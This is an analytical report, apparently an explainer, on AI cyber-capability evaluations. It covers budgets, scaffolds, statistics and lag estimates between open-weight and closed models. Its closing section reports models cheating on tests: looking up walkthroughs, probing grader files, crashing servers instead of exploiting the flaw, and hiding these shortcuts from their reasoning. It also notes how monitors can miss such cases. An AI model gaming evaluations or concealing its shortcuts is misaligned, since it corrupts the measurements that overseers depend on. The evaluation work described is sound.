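AISI's fixed budget cap keeps models comparable over time but understates what the newest ones can do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing all models across the same wide range of budgets and publishing the full curve of score against budget. This would keep models comparable and remove much of the understatement, but it would require rerunning old models at budgets not used in their original tests, and some of those models may no longer be available.

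Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Claude Opus 4.6, so a comparison that gives each model 50 million tokens involves spending five times as much on Mythos Preview. This hardly matters for judging what a model can do, but a comparison at equal cost would be better for judging which model a criminal would choose to use.

A single cap for all tasks is also very uneven. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, separates two reasons why models use more compute. They may be doing larger tasks, which also cost more when people do them, or they may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. Only the second makes a model less economical. At the rate Opus 4.6 cost on The Last Ones, 2.5 million tokens come to about $2, while a 12-hour task would take at least $1,200 of an expert's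 time. AISI could instead set each task's budget at, say, 1% of the human cost. That would be about 15 million tokens for the 12-hour task and 0.3 million for a 15-minute one, and the rule could stay the same from year to year.

Large token budgets are inexpensive for a government institute. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average in March, and all cost less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Irregular's runs ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. These sums would still be small if a newer model cost several times as much. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". This will become true as tasks get longer. In an Epoch AI benchmark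 that AISI cites, a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software, which would cost about $800 at the Opus 4.6 rate. For now, time may limit evaluators more than money does, because they often get only a few days with an unreleased model.

Irregular has proposed choosing the budget by cost per success, with failed attempts included. This cost is high when the budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a good guide to what an attack would cost someone who wants value for money, but a poor guide to the most a model can do, because a government-backed attacker might pay ten times as much for a success late in a run. To measure that maximum, AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more compute no longer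 lets the model solve new tasks.

Evaluators may also be able to learn more from short runs. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models, while the full evaluation takes 535 runs of up to 50 million tokens each. But they found that new models solve new tasks in ways that are hard to predict. An institute could therefore use short runs to find out quickly whether a new model is better, but not how much a determined user could get out of it.

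### Scaffolds, effort and model versions

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, sets out a standard procedure for elicitation. It covers methods such as prompting a model to plan, giving it tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such methods improved performance by the same amount as using 5 to 20 times more training compute.

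The protocol is a checklist. Researchers choose a baseline and decide how to analyse the results. As in the o1 test, they run a small pilot and fix major faults before going further. They also guard against data leakage, such as tuning a prompt on the test tasks, which would make a model look better than it would on new ones. Finally, they record what failed as well as what worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. AISI admits that parts of this process are closer to craft than science.

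The protocol doesn't settle how much effort is enough. METR (2024) had earlier advised evaluators to use the best available scaffold and tools and, ideally, as much elicitation as possible, but described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". For AISI, the right amount depends on whom the test is meant to represent. A novice might use a model as is, while a well-funded group could build special software and run many copies. Light elicitation can therefore be adequate for assessing what the novice could do but underestimate what the group could do.

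Evaluators also disagree about whether all models should use the same scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold on their non-cyber benchmarks, and describe their results as a lower bound. A shared scaffold makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models, though it may suit one of them better. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an academic benchmark, instead ran most models in their own developers' software, such as GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. This is closer to what users get, but each score measures the model and its software together. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1, had no such software and ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, so a low score for either could partly reflect a poor fit with Claude Code. The benchmark also stopped every task after two hours, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's run through AISI's Zero Energy range took more than five hours.

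The model itself can change during testing. Developers often give evaluators a checkpoint, a version saved partway through development. After testing two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, AISI noted that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model. A test of an early checkpoint may therefore understate what the released model can do.

Because the budget, setup and number of attempts can change the score, failures are harder to interpret than successes. A model that completes an attack without cheating is capable of it, but a failure after light elicitation shows only that the model did not succeed in those attempts with that software and budget. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex, the model did well on separate parts of attacks but couldn't reliably combine them in long scenarios. Irregular concluded that the model did not yet demonstrate the ability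 to carry out full operations, which is the right wording because saying it "cannot" would need more evidence. Irregular added that other scaffolds and elicitation might be necessary to find the model's upper limit.

Some failures are evidence that a model lacks an ability. Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving on The Last Ones well before its budget ran out, so a lack of tokens doesn't explain its failure. If it had stalled at the same point with several different scaffolds, and the records showed it making the same mistake with working tools, inability would be the most likely explanation. A failure is much weaker evidence of inability if the run ended while the score was still rising.

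### What three successes in ten can show

Even with a fixed setup, a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Ten attempts therefore give only a rough estimate of its true success rate, meaning the share of attempts that would succeed over thousands of runs. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for some of AISI's range results, calculated with the standard Clopper–Pearson method. It also includes the interval for zero successes for comparison.

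| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–31% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 74–100% |

The interval for three successes in ten attempts extends from 7% to 65% because a true success rate at either end could plausibly produce that result. At a true rate of 7%, a model would still succeed three or more times in about one of every 40 sets of ten attempts, and at 65% it would succeed three times or fewer about as often. So when Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI had shown that the model could carry out the attack, but not whether it would usually succeed or fail.

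The intervals for 3 and 6 successes overlap a great deal. Intervals can overlap even when two rates differ significantly, but a direct comparison (Fisher's exact test) gives a p-value of 0.37, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. With the older checkpoint at 3 of 10, the newer one would have needed 9 of 10 to bring the p-value below 0.05. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

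The two results are still useful for comparison. Someone who started by treating every value of each success rate as equally likely should now think it about 90% likely that the newer checkpoint is better. That may be enough for an agency deciding whether to prepare for stronger models, but it doesn't justify reporting that the success rate has doubled.

The most important results are often the most uncertain because they come from fewer runs. AISI says it ran each task in its narrow suite about ten times for older models but only five times for newer ones. On The Last Ones, there are fewer runs beyond 10 million tokens, so there is the least data on how models perform with large budgets.

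A suite of many tasks gives a more precise average, but treating every run as independent overstates that precision. With five attempts at each of 71 tasks (355 runs) and half of the runs succeeding, the margin of error lies between about 5 and 12 percentage points either way. It would be about 5 points if all the runs were independent, and about 12 if the model always succeeded or always failed on a given task, because the repeats would then add no information.

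AISI built HiBayES, a framework for hierarchical Bayesian modelling, to analyse results in which runs belong to tasks and tasks belong to larger groups. This standard statistical approach estimates how much results vary at each level, so repeats of one task don't count as new evidence about other tasks. It also uses results from related tasks to make estimates based on few runs more stable. Suppose a model solves a task in all five attempts but solves similar tasks only 60% of the time. If the analysis gives the similar tasks as much weight as the five runs, it estimates the success rate for this task at 80% instead of 100%. This adjustment improves the estimate if the tasks are alike, but can make it too low if this one is unusually easy.

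Evaluators can choose more carefully which tests to repeat, though better analysis can't replace missing runs. AISI's open-source tool optstop repeats each test until the estimate is precise or stable enough. Estimating a success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 attempts, while a rate near 10% or 90% takes about 35. Running every task equally often therefore gives some tasks more attempts than they need and leaves others with too few.

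Evaluators must decide when to stop testing based on how precise their estimate is, not on whether they like the result. Someone who stops as soon as a model looks dangerous will overstate the danger, and someone who stops as soon as it looks safe will overstate the safety. Rare successes need particular care because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once. A model that has failed a task ten times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 31%.

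## How do evaluators measure how far one model trails another?

Policymakers often want to know how many months one group of models is behind another. AISI uses this lag to estimate how long defenders have before today's strongest cyber abilities become available in open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove.

To measure the lag between models, CAISI combines each model's results on several benchmarks into one ability score and compares the scores over time. AISI looks for an earlier closed model that did about as well on the same tasks.

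### One score from many tests

Averaging is a poor way to combine benchmark scores when models haven't all taken the same benchmarks. Suppose model A took only an old, easy benchmark and scored 60%, while model B took only a new, hard one and scored 40%. An average puts A ahead. But if a third model scored 80% on the old benchmark and 30% on the new one, it beat A and lost to B, so B is probably the strongest. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found in simulations that simple averages can be badly wrong when many results are missing and tasks differ in difficulty.

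Item response theory deals with this by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Researchers developed it for exams, and CAISI treats models as the students and tasks as the questions. In its evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gives the probability that a model solves a task as

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the same function as in the time-horizon formula. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit a record of which models solved which tasks. It weights subject areas equally, and benchmarks equally within each area, so 285 hacking puzzles don't outweigh 30 maths problems just because there are more of them.

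CAISI then reports ability on a scale like chess's Elo ratings, where each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task has odds of 1 to 1. With 400 more points, its odds would be 10 to 1, which is a chance of 10/11, or about 91%.

| Chance before | Odds before | Odds with 400 more points | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 10 to 9 | 53% |
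| 50% | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 90 to 1 | 99% |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* described 400 points as a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task, when it is a tenfold jump in the odds. The probability can't rise tenfold for any task the model already solves more than a tenth of the time.

CAISI chose this version of the theory, which has only one number per task, because it is simple and predicts results well. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) compared it with versions that have two or three numbers per task and made the same choice. But AI benchmarks have few models and many tasks, while exams usually have many students and few questions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,000 conditions and found that the estimation tools that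 can handle large benchmarks may rank models unreliably when there are few models or when the models' abilities don't follow a bell curve. According to *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), 30 models are too few to estimate the properties of individual tasks well, and CAISI used 35.

This is probably a bigger problem for CAISI's estimates of task difficulty than for its ability scores, since most models attempt hundreds of tasks but at most 35 models attempt each task. CAISI could check by simulating results from its fitted statistical model and seeing whether the method recovers the abilities used in the simulation.

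### From points to months

DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 had about a 93% chance.

CAISI turns this into months by finding when American models reached DeepSeek's level. GPT-5 performed similarly and had come out about eight months earlier, so that was DeepSeek's lag. CAISI also draws a trend line for each country, and the horizontal distance between them gives the lag. In its July report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted these lines only to models that scored higher than every earlier model from the same country, starting with o1.

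The lag in months depends on how fast the leading models are improving. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the American frontier rose about 460 points in a little over eight months, or roughly 55 points a month. If it had risen twice as fast, the same gap in points would have equaled a lag of about four months. The lag can therefore shrink while the gap in ability grows.

The 95% interval for DeepSeek's score is 28 points either way, or about half a month at that pace. The choice of tests can change the lag by much more than this sampling error.

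### DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2

The eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 comes mostly from non-cyber benchmarks. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Only one was a cyber benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult CTF puzzles. DeepSeek scored 32% on it, the same as the small model GPT-5.4 mini, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

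The cyber result alone therefore suggests that DeepSeek was behind Opus 4.6, which was about two months older. It doesn't show how many months behind, because CAISI's table has no score for GPT-5 or any other model of that age. DeepSeek's 32% is also partly a prediction, because CAISI ran only some of the puzzles and used item response theory to estimate the results for the rest. If CAISI based those estimates on DeepSeek's overall ability score, the model's maths and science results influenced its cyber score.

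For GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted a separate model to cyber results only, from CTF-Archive, ExploitBench and two older benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's cyber ability with that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall ability with that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. The table gives scores on the two newer cyber benchmarks.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
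|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | 66% |

Opus 4.8 is almost level with GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but 22 points behind it on CTF-Archive. A single ability score can't represent this difference, because in CAISI's formula the ratio between two models' odds of solving a task is the same for every task. The cyber score is an average of different skills, so it would change with a different mix of benchmarks.

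The overall lag appears to have fallen from eight months in April to six in July, but CAISI had also changed its tests. The July report lists no benchmark for abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek had scored 46% and GPT-5.5 79%. Dropping it may have made the Chinese models' lag look smaller.

### Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, a week after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's cyber abilities. They tested it on ExploitBench and The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range.

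*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the V8 browser engine. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable software and the patch that fixes it, and has 300 turns to build an attack. A program checks for 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice, which counts as a full exploit. CAISI's percentage score is the share of milestones reached, so a model can score well above zero without completing a full exploit.

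| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench milestones | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full exploits | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the best closed model completed it in seven of ten. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.02), and the exploit results also show Kimi K3 behind. These results gave the institutes good grounds for placing Kimi K3 "significantly below" the leaders.

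How large the gap looks depends on the measure. Kimi K3 achieved none of the full exploits but nearly a third of the milestones. In May, Lee and Brumley had found that none of eight publicly available models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, achieved a full exploit in their main test. Only Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, succeeded, on 18 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 had therefore not reached the level of Mythos Preview, but its lack of full exploits doesn't show that it was behind the public American models of that spring.

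The milestones suggest that GPT-5.5, which scored 41% in CAISI's earlier test, was somewhat better. But GLM-5.2 scored 21% in that test and 24% in the joint assessment, and CAISI doesn't explain the change, so differences of a few points between the two reports mean little.

The joint assessment doesn't estimate Kimi K3's lag in months, and readers can't easily work it out from the headline comparison because the report doesn't name the leading American models. Results on The Last Ones allow a rough estimate, since Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is close to the 16 that AISI reported for Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier.

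CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on its chart of cyber ability over time, using only the model's ExploitBench score. CAISI said the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests it could run, and it gave the score a wider confidence interval than the others. The interval accounts for the small number of tasks, but not for the possibility that Kimi K3 is much worse at attacking browsers than at other cyber tasks.

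The Decoder offers a possible reason for such a weakness. A US official had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so its models' outputs would teach general skills better than exploit development. Distillation would therefore explain the results, but they would also make sense if Moonshot chose to spend little effort on exploits.

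### How officials restated the finding

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, wrote that the report showed Kimi K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models". He added that the United States continues to lead in frontier AI. The report tested only cyber capabilities, so it supports the statement about Kimi K3 in that area but can't support a claim about AI in general.

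However, a few days earlier, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) had reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. AISI was more careful than Lutnick and wrote in its one-line summary that Kimi K3 trails leading American models "on cyber capability".

Other readers of the report emphasised the danger instead. TechInformed put the single completed attack in its headline, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited the institutes' finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks. He also wrote that Chinese models were "potentially only 3-6 months behind" in general ability, an estimate that the institutes neither made nor tested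 in their joint assessment.

### Matching models instead of scoring them

AISI compares models' results directly, without a statistical model. For its July 2026 estimate, it gave each model five attempts at 70 of its narrow cyber tasks and compared average success rates. It then found the earlier closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two release dates. It did the same with the average number of steps on The Last Ones.

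GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, at all four difficulty levels on the narrow tasks. On the range, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The matches stayed the same when AISI used all 96 tasks and a budget of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, so the lower token budget did not cause the result.

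For GLM-5.2, the two ends of AISI's estimate of four to seven months are results from different tests, not a margin of error. AISI's summary also applies the estimate to DeepSeek V4, but DeepSeek's lag on The Last Ones must have been more than seven months, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it came out.

AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. If the larger lag is real, step counts alone can't explain it. Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026) suggests that open models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than proprietary ones. A long attack would expose this weakness more than a short puzzle would.

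### Kimi K3.1 Pro catches up with June

On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new ranges with stronger security. Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI chose Mythos 5 for comparison because it represented the frontier of closed models in June 2026.

Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on Doing Life, a small corporate network, in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi also completed a harder version once, while Mythos 5 came close but failed. Neither completed Zero Energy. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that both models used the same agent setup and that Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards disabled.

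"Comparable" is a fair description, but ten attempts per model can't show that the two are equal. If Mythos 5's true success rate were 40% and Kimi's only 20%, Kimi would still match or beat Mythos 5 in more than a fifth of such tests.

AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four months after Mythos 5, and its weights about five months after, so this gap falls within the July estimate. But the comparable July result, for GLM-5.2 on a range, was a gap of almost seven months. On ranges alone, the gap seems to have narrowed, although AISI used different ranges and each estimate is based on a single open model.

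Nobody can yet measure the lag on Zero Energy, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have solved it but no open-weight model has. The lag will keep growing until one does. Martin reports that the UK's NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027, which roughly fits a lag of four to seven months.

General benchmarks are a poor guide to how far one model trails another in cyber capability. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above GPT-6 Astra on a general index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anyone using that index would conclude that there was no lag. Part of the difference between Kimi's general and cyber performance may be deliberate. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot said it had cut hacking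 data before releasing the weights. Others could restore some of the lost skill by training the published model further.

### Why one model has several lags

The table compares the estimates for the three models whose closed counterparts the evaluators named.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest earlier model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
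| DeepSeek V4 | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 | CAISI, five areas | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 | AISI, The Last Ones | worse than Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
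| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, new ranges | Mythos 5 | about 4 months |

DeepSeek V4's measured lag varies by at least six months depending on the test. The most reassuring result for the method is that AISI and CAISI, using different tasks and calculations, both found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in cyber ability.

The measured gap also depends on the reference model. In 2025, CAISI tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on two cyber benchmarks. The model trailed GPT-5 by 15 percentage points and Claude Opus 4 by 16 on CVE-Bench, but on Cybench it trailed GPT-5 by 34 points and Opus 4 by only 7. It beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, by 8 points on CVE-Bench and trailed it by almost 10 on Cybench. An analyst could use these results to describe Kimi K2 Thinking as far behind American models, slightly behind them, or ahead of them if the comparison is limited to open-weight models.

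Matching also limits AISI to reporting lags that correspond to an actual release, and leading closed models come out no more than once every month or two. A model slightly better than Opus 4.5 and one slightly worse than Opus 4.6 might get lags three months apart. CAISI's trend lines avoid these jumps, but they assume steady progress, so they adjust only gradually when a model such as Mythos Preview suddenly moves the frontier.

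Neither method accounts for price either. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would narrow the gap on tasks where DeepSeek sometimes succeeds, but not on tasks where it always gets stuck at the same step.

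### Who chose the tests?

DeepSeek's model is two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI attributes the difference to the private tests in its suite, which developers can't have trained on. In one of these, PortBench, models translate software from one programming language to another. DeepSeek's model scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%, although the two were much closer on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark.

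Critics can object that outsiders can't check whether PortBench's tasks are fair, and that CAISI, as a US government agency, has an interest in showing that American models lead. CAISI says it committed to its suite in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results. That answers the charge that it picked tests after seeing DeepSeek's scores, but the suite could still have favored American models from the start. The commitment would be more convincing if CAISI published its list of benchmarks before each evaluation.

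The cyber benchmarks CTF-Archive and ExploitBench are both public, so outsiders can inspect them, but developers can also train on them. Lee and Brumley even published records of the public models' attempts. Contamination could make a newer open model look closer to the frontier than it is, but it probably doesn't explain GLM-5.2's result, since AISI found the same four-month lag with a suite that includes private tasks.

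### Did the open models get a fair test?

AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their abilities. A user who downloads a model can spend weeks adapting the model or the software around it.

CAISI took some precautions. It ran the open models on its own servers with the developers' recommended settings and reproduced some of the developers' published scores to rule out faults. For the maths tests, it used Z.ai's prompt; scores were 5–10% lower without it. Its token budget for CTF-Archive counts reread text at a small fraction of the weight of new output, so a model is not heavily penalised for rereading a long history.

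An identical setup can still favour some models. Lee and Brumley tested this by sending models reminders during ExploitBench runs, such as a reminder to submit partial work. They counted the flaws on which each model reached the middle tier of milestones. With reminders, the count rose from 13 to 22 for GPT-5.5 and from 0 to 3 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, but fell from 16 to 8 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, partly because more of its runs crashed. CAISI ran ExploitBench with reminders switched on.

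Such effects can change a measured lag by months. At 55 points a month, a better scaffold that raised an open model's success rate from 40% to 54% on typical tasks would add about 100 points and cut its lag by almost two months. *Model or Scaffold?* cites work on SWE-Bench Verified in which changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 30 percentage points. A rise of that size, from 40% to 70%, would cut the lag by about four months, as much as GLM-5.2's entire cyber lag.

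The closed models would also improve with better scaffolds, so tuning only the open ones would make the gap look too small. AISI could measure the effect by having one team spend the same number of days tuning the setup for GLM-5.2 and for Opus 4.6 on separate practice tasks, then repeating the 70-task comparison.

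## What happens to the results when models cheat or the test environment fails?

Success rates, time horizons and lags are all calculated on the assumption that a model solved the task if it produced the flag. Usually it did, but it may instead have found the answer online or satisfied the scoring program in some other way. A model that produced no flag may have failed because the test was broken.

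### What counts as cheating?

Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in 2025, say that a model cheats when it solves a task in a way that undermines the measurement, by exploiting a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it. They describe two kinds. In solution contamination, the model obtains information that reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scoring program without doing what the task was meant to test.

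AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, uses a broader definition. A model cheats if it tries to reach the goal by a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules, even if the shortcut fails. Hamin and Edelman don't count failed attempts, so the two institutes' cheating rates aren't comparable. Neither definition requires an intent to deceive. CAISI's *Background* explains that a score is misleading whenever a model solves a task in a way the evaluator didn't intend, even if nobody told the model not to.

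Cheating makes a model's score too high when it succeeds, but a failed attempt can make the score too low, because the model may use up its token budget looking for a shortcut before it solves a task it could have solved. Faults in the test can also make scores too low, and AISI warned in 2025 that bugs could lead evaluators who look only at pass rates to underestimate a model. Cheating also distorts comparisons, since a model that breaks the rules may well outscore an equally skilled one that follows them.

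### Answers on the internet

In 2025 CAISI built an AI tool to search the records of its past evaluations for cheating. On Cybench, the 40 puzzles from the 2024 test of o1, the tool found runs in which a model had looked up a solution posted after the original competition. GPT-5 had done this successfully three times and o3 once. On CVE-Bench, where a model must exploit a particular known flaw, several models had produced the required effect without using the flaw, for instance by crashing the server.

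Hamin and Edelman report successful cheating in 0.3% of the Cybench records and 4.8% of the CVE-Bench records. Both figures are minimums because the tool may have missed cases.

An error of 0.3% hardly changes a benchmark's average, but the effect on one model can be larger. If GPT-5's three cases were on three different puzzles that it otherwise never solved, with ten attempts at each puzzle, they would add 0.75 percentage points to its Pass@1 score but 7.5 points to its Pass@10 score, since Pass@10 counts a puzzle as solved after a single success. All four Cybench cases came from newer, more capable models, so they would also make progress look slightly faster than it was.

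On CVE-Bench, several models found loopholes in the same few tasks. The search covered only 15 tasks, so one loophole can raise a model's score by up to 6.7 percentage points if the model uses it every time. Effects can be larger on other benchmarks. CAISI cites work by Scale AI, another evaluator, in which models' performance fell by about 15% when they lost access to a website that hosted many of the test questions.

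CAISI could easily have prevented some of this cheating. It had accidentally left one Cybench flag in a configuration file that the models could open. Its Cybench instructions also didn't forbid models to look up flags or walkthroughs, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. CAISI has since added that rule and told models that they may inspect the source code of the software they attack on CVE-Bench. Human researchers often do this, but the old rules seemed to forbid it.

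### Rates of 8% to 14%

For its July 2026 study, AISI had an AI monitor read the full record of each run in its cyber evaluations. Every model tested had tried to cheat, unprompted, in some runs. The most common methods included searching the internet for solutions and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 "cheated" in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. But AISI's chart counts the runs in which models attempted to cheat. AISI's staff also read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no cheating went undetected in those results. It would therefore be wrong to subtract 14 points from GPT-5.4's score.

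GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, which would be five attempts at each of the 95 tasks AISI's narrow suite had in the spring. Even if the runs were independent, the margin of error would be about three points either way, so the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real if AISI ran both about equally often.

AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it attempts to cheat. CAISI's *Background*, by contrast, cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly and found that more capable models generally cheated more. Both findings could be right, because finding a shortcut that works takes skill. Successful cheating could therefore become more common as models improve, even if attempts don't.

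The rates are also lower bounds. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it misses by testing it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. If it misses one in five, GPT-5.4's true rate would be nearly 18%. The test probably underestimates the misses, because cases that people have already noticed are likely easier to detect. Models also cheat in different ways, so the monitor may miss more of one model's cheating than another's, which could change their order.

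Asking the models is not a reliable alternative, because they did not consistently acknowledge their attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some of those answers may reflect a misunderstanding of the rules. The models also often took the shortcut without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action. In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI couldn't examine this for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

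### Reading the transcripts

People can't read everything a model does in a long run. If only 1% of a run of 100 million tokens is new text, that is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Ten such runs would take one person about three months of full-time work.

Evaluators therefore use AI reviewers to choose which transcripts people should read. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a tool that gives each of three models the transcript, the score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. Each model reports any cheating it finds, with a confidence from 1 to 10 and the relevant message numbers. CAISI averages the confidence scores and reports cases that average 5 or more. People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

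Averaging the reviewers' scores reduces false alarms from a single reviewer, but it can also hide a case that only one reviewer detected. If one model reports a confidence of 9 out of 10, the other two find nothing, and CAISI counts those two as zeros, the average is 3 and the case goes unreported. The reviewers have an "other" category for unfamiliar methods, but the examples that make them more accurate cover only known methods.

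The intended solution is a particularly useful part of the prompt. CAISI found that reviewers often mistook legitimate solutions to CTF tasks for cheating until it showed them how the designers expected a model to find the flag. Evaluators can't provide an intended solution for some of the newest tests. AISI planted no route into Zero Energy, and for many of Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges, nobody knows in advance whether a solution exists. Evaluators hope to see unexpected solutions on these tests, so reviewers have to judge whether each one used a weakness in the target or a fault in the test. They will probably disagree more often about that than about whether a model copied a walkthrough.

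AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI built with Meridian Labs. The tool runs "scanners" over thousands of transcripts. One scanner looks for refusals, another for calls to tools that don't exist, and a third for signs that a model has identified the task as a test and might be deliberately underperforming. The scanners can reveal reasons why a score may be too low as well as too high. AISI recommends comparing a sample of each scanner's results with human judgments, and using several people where the judgment is subjective.

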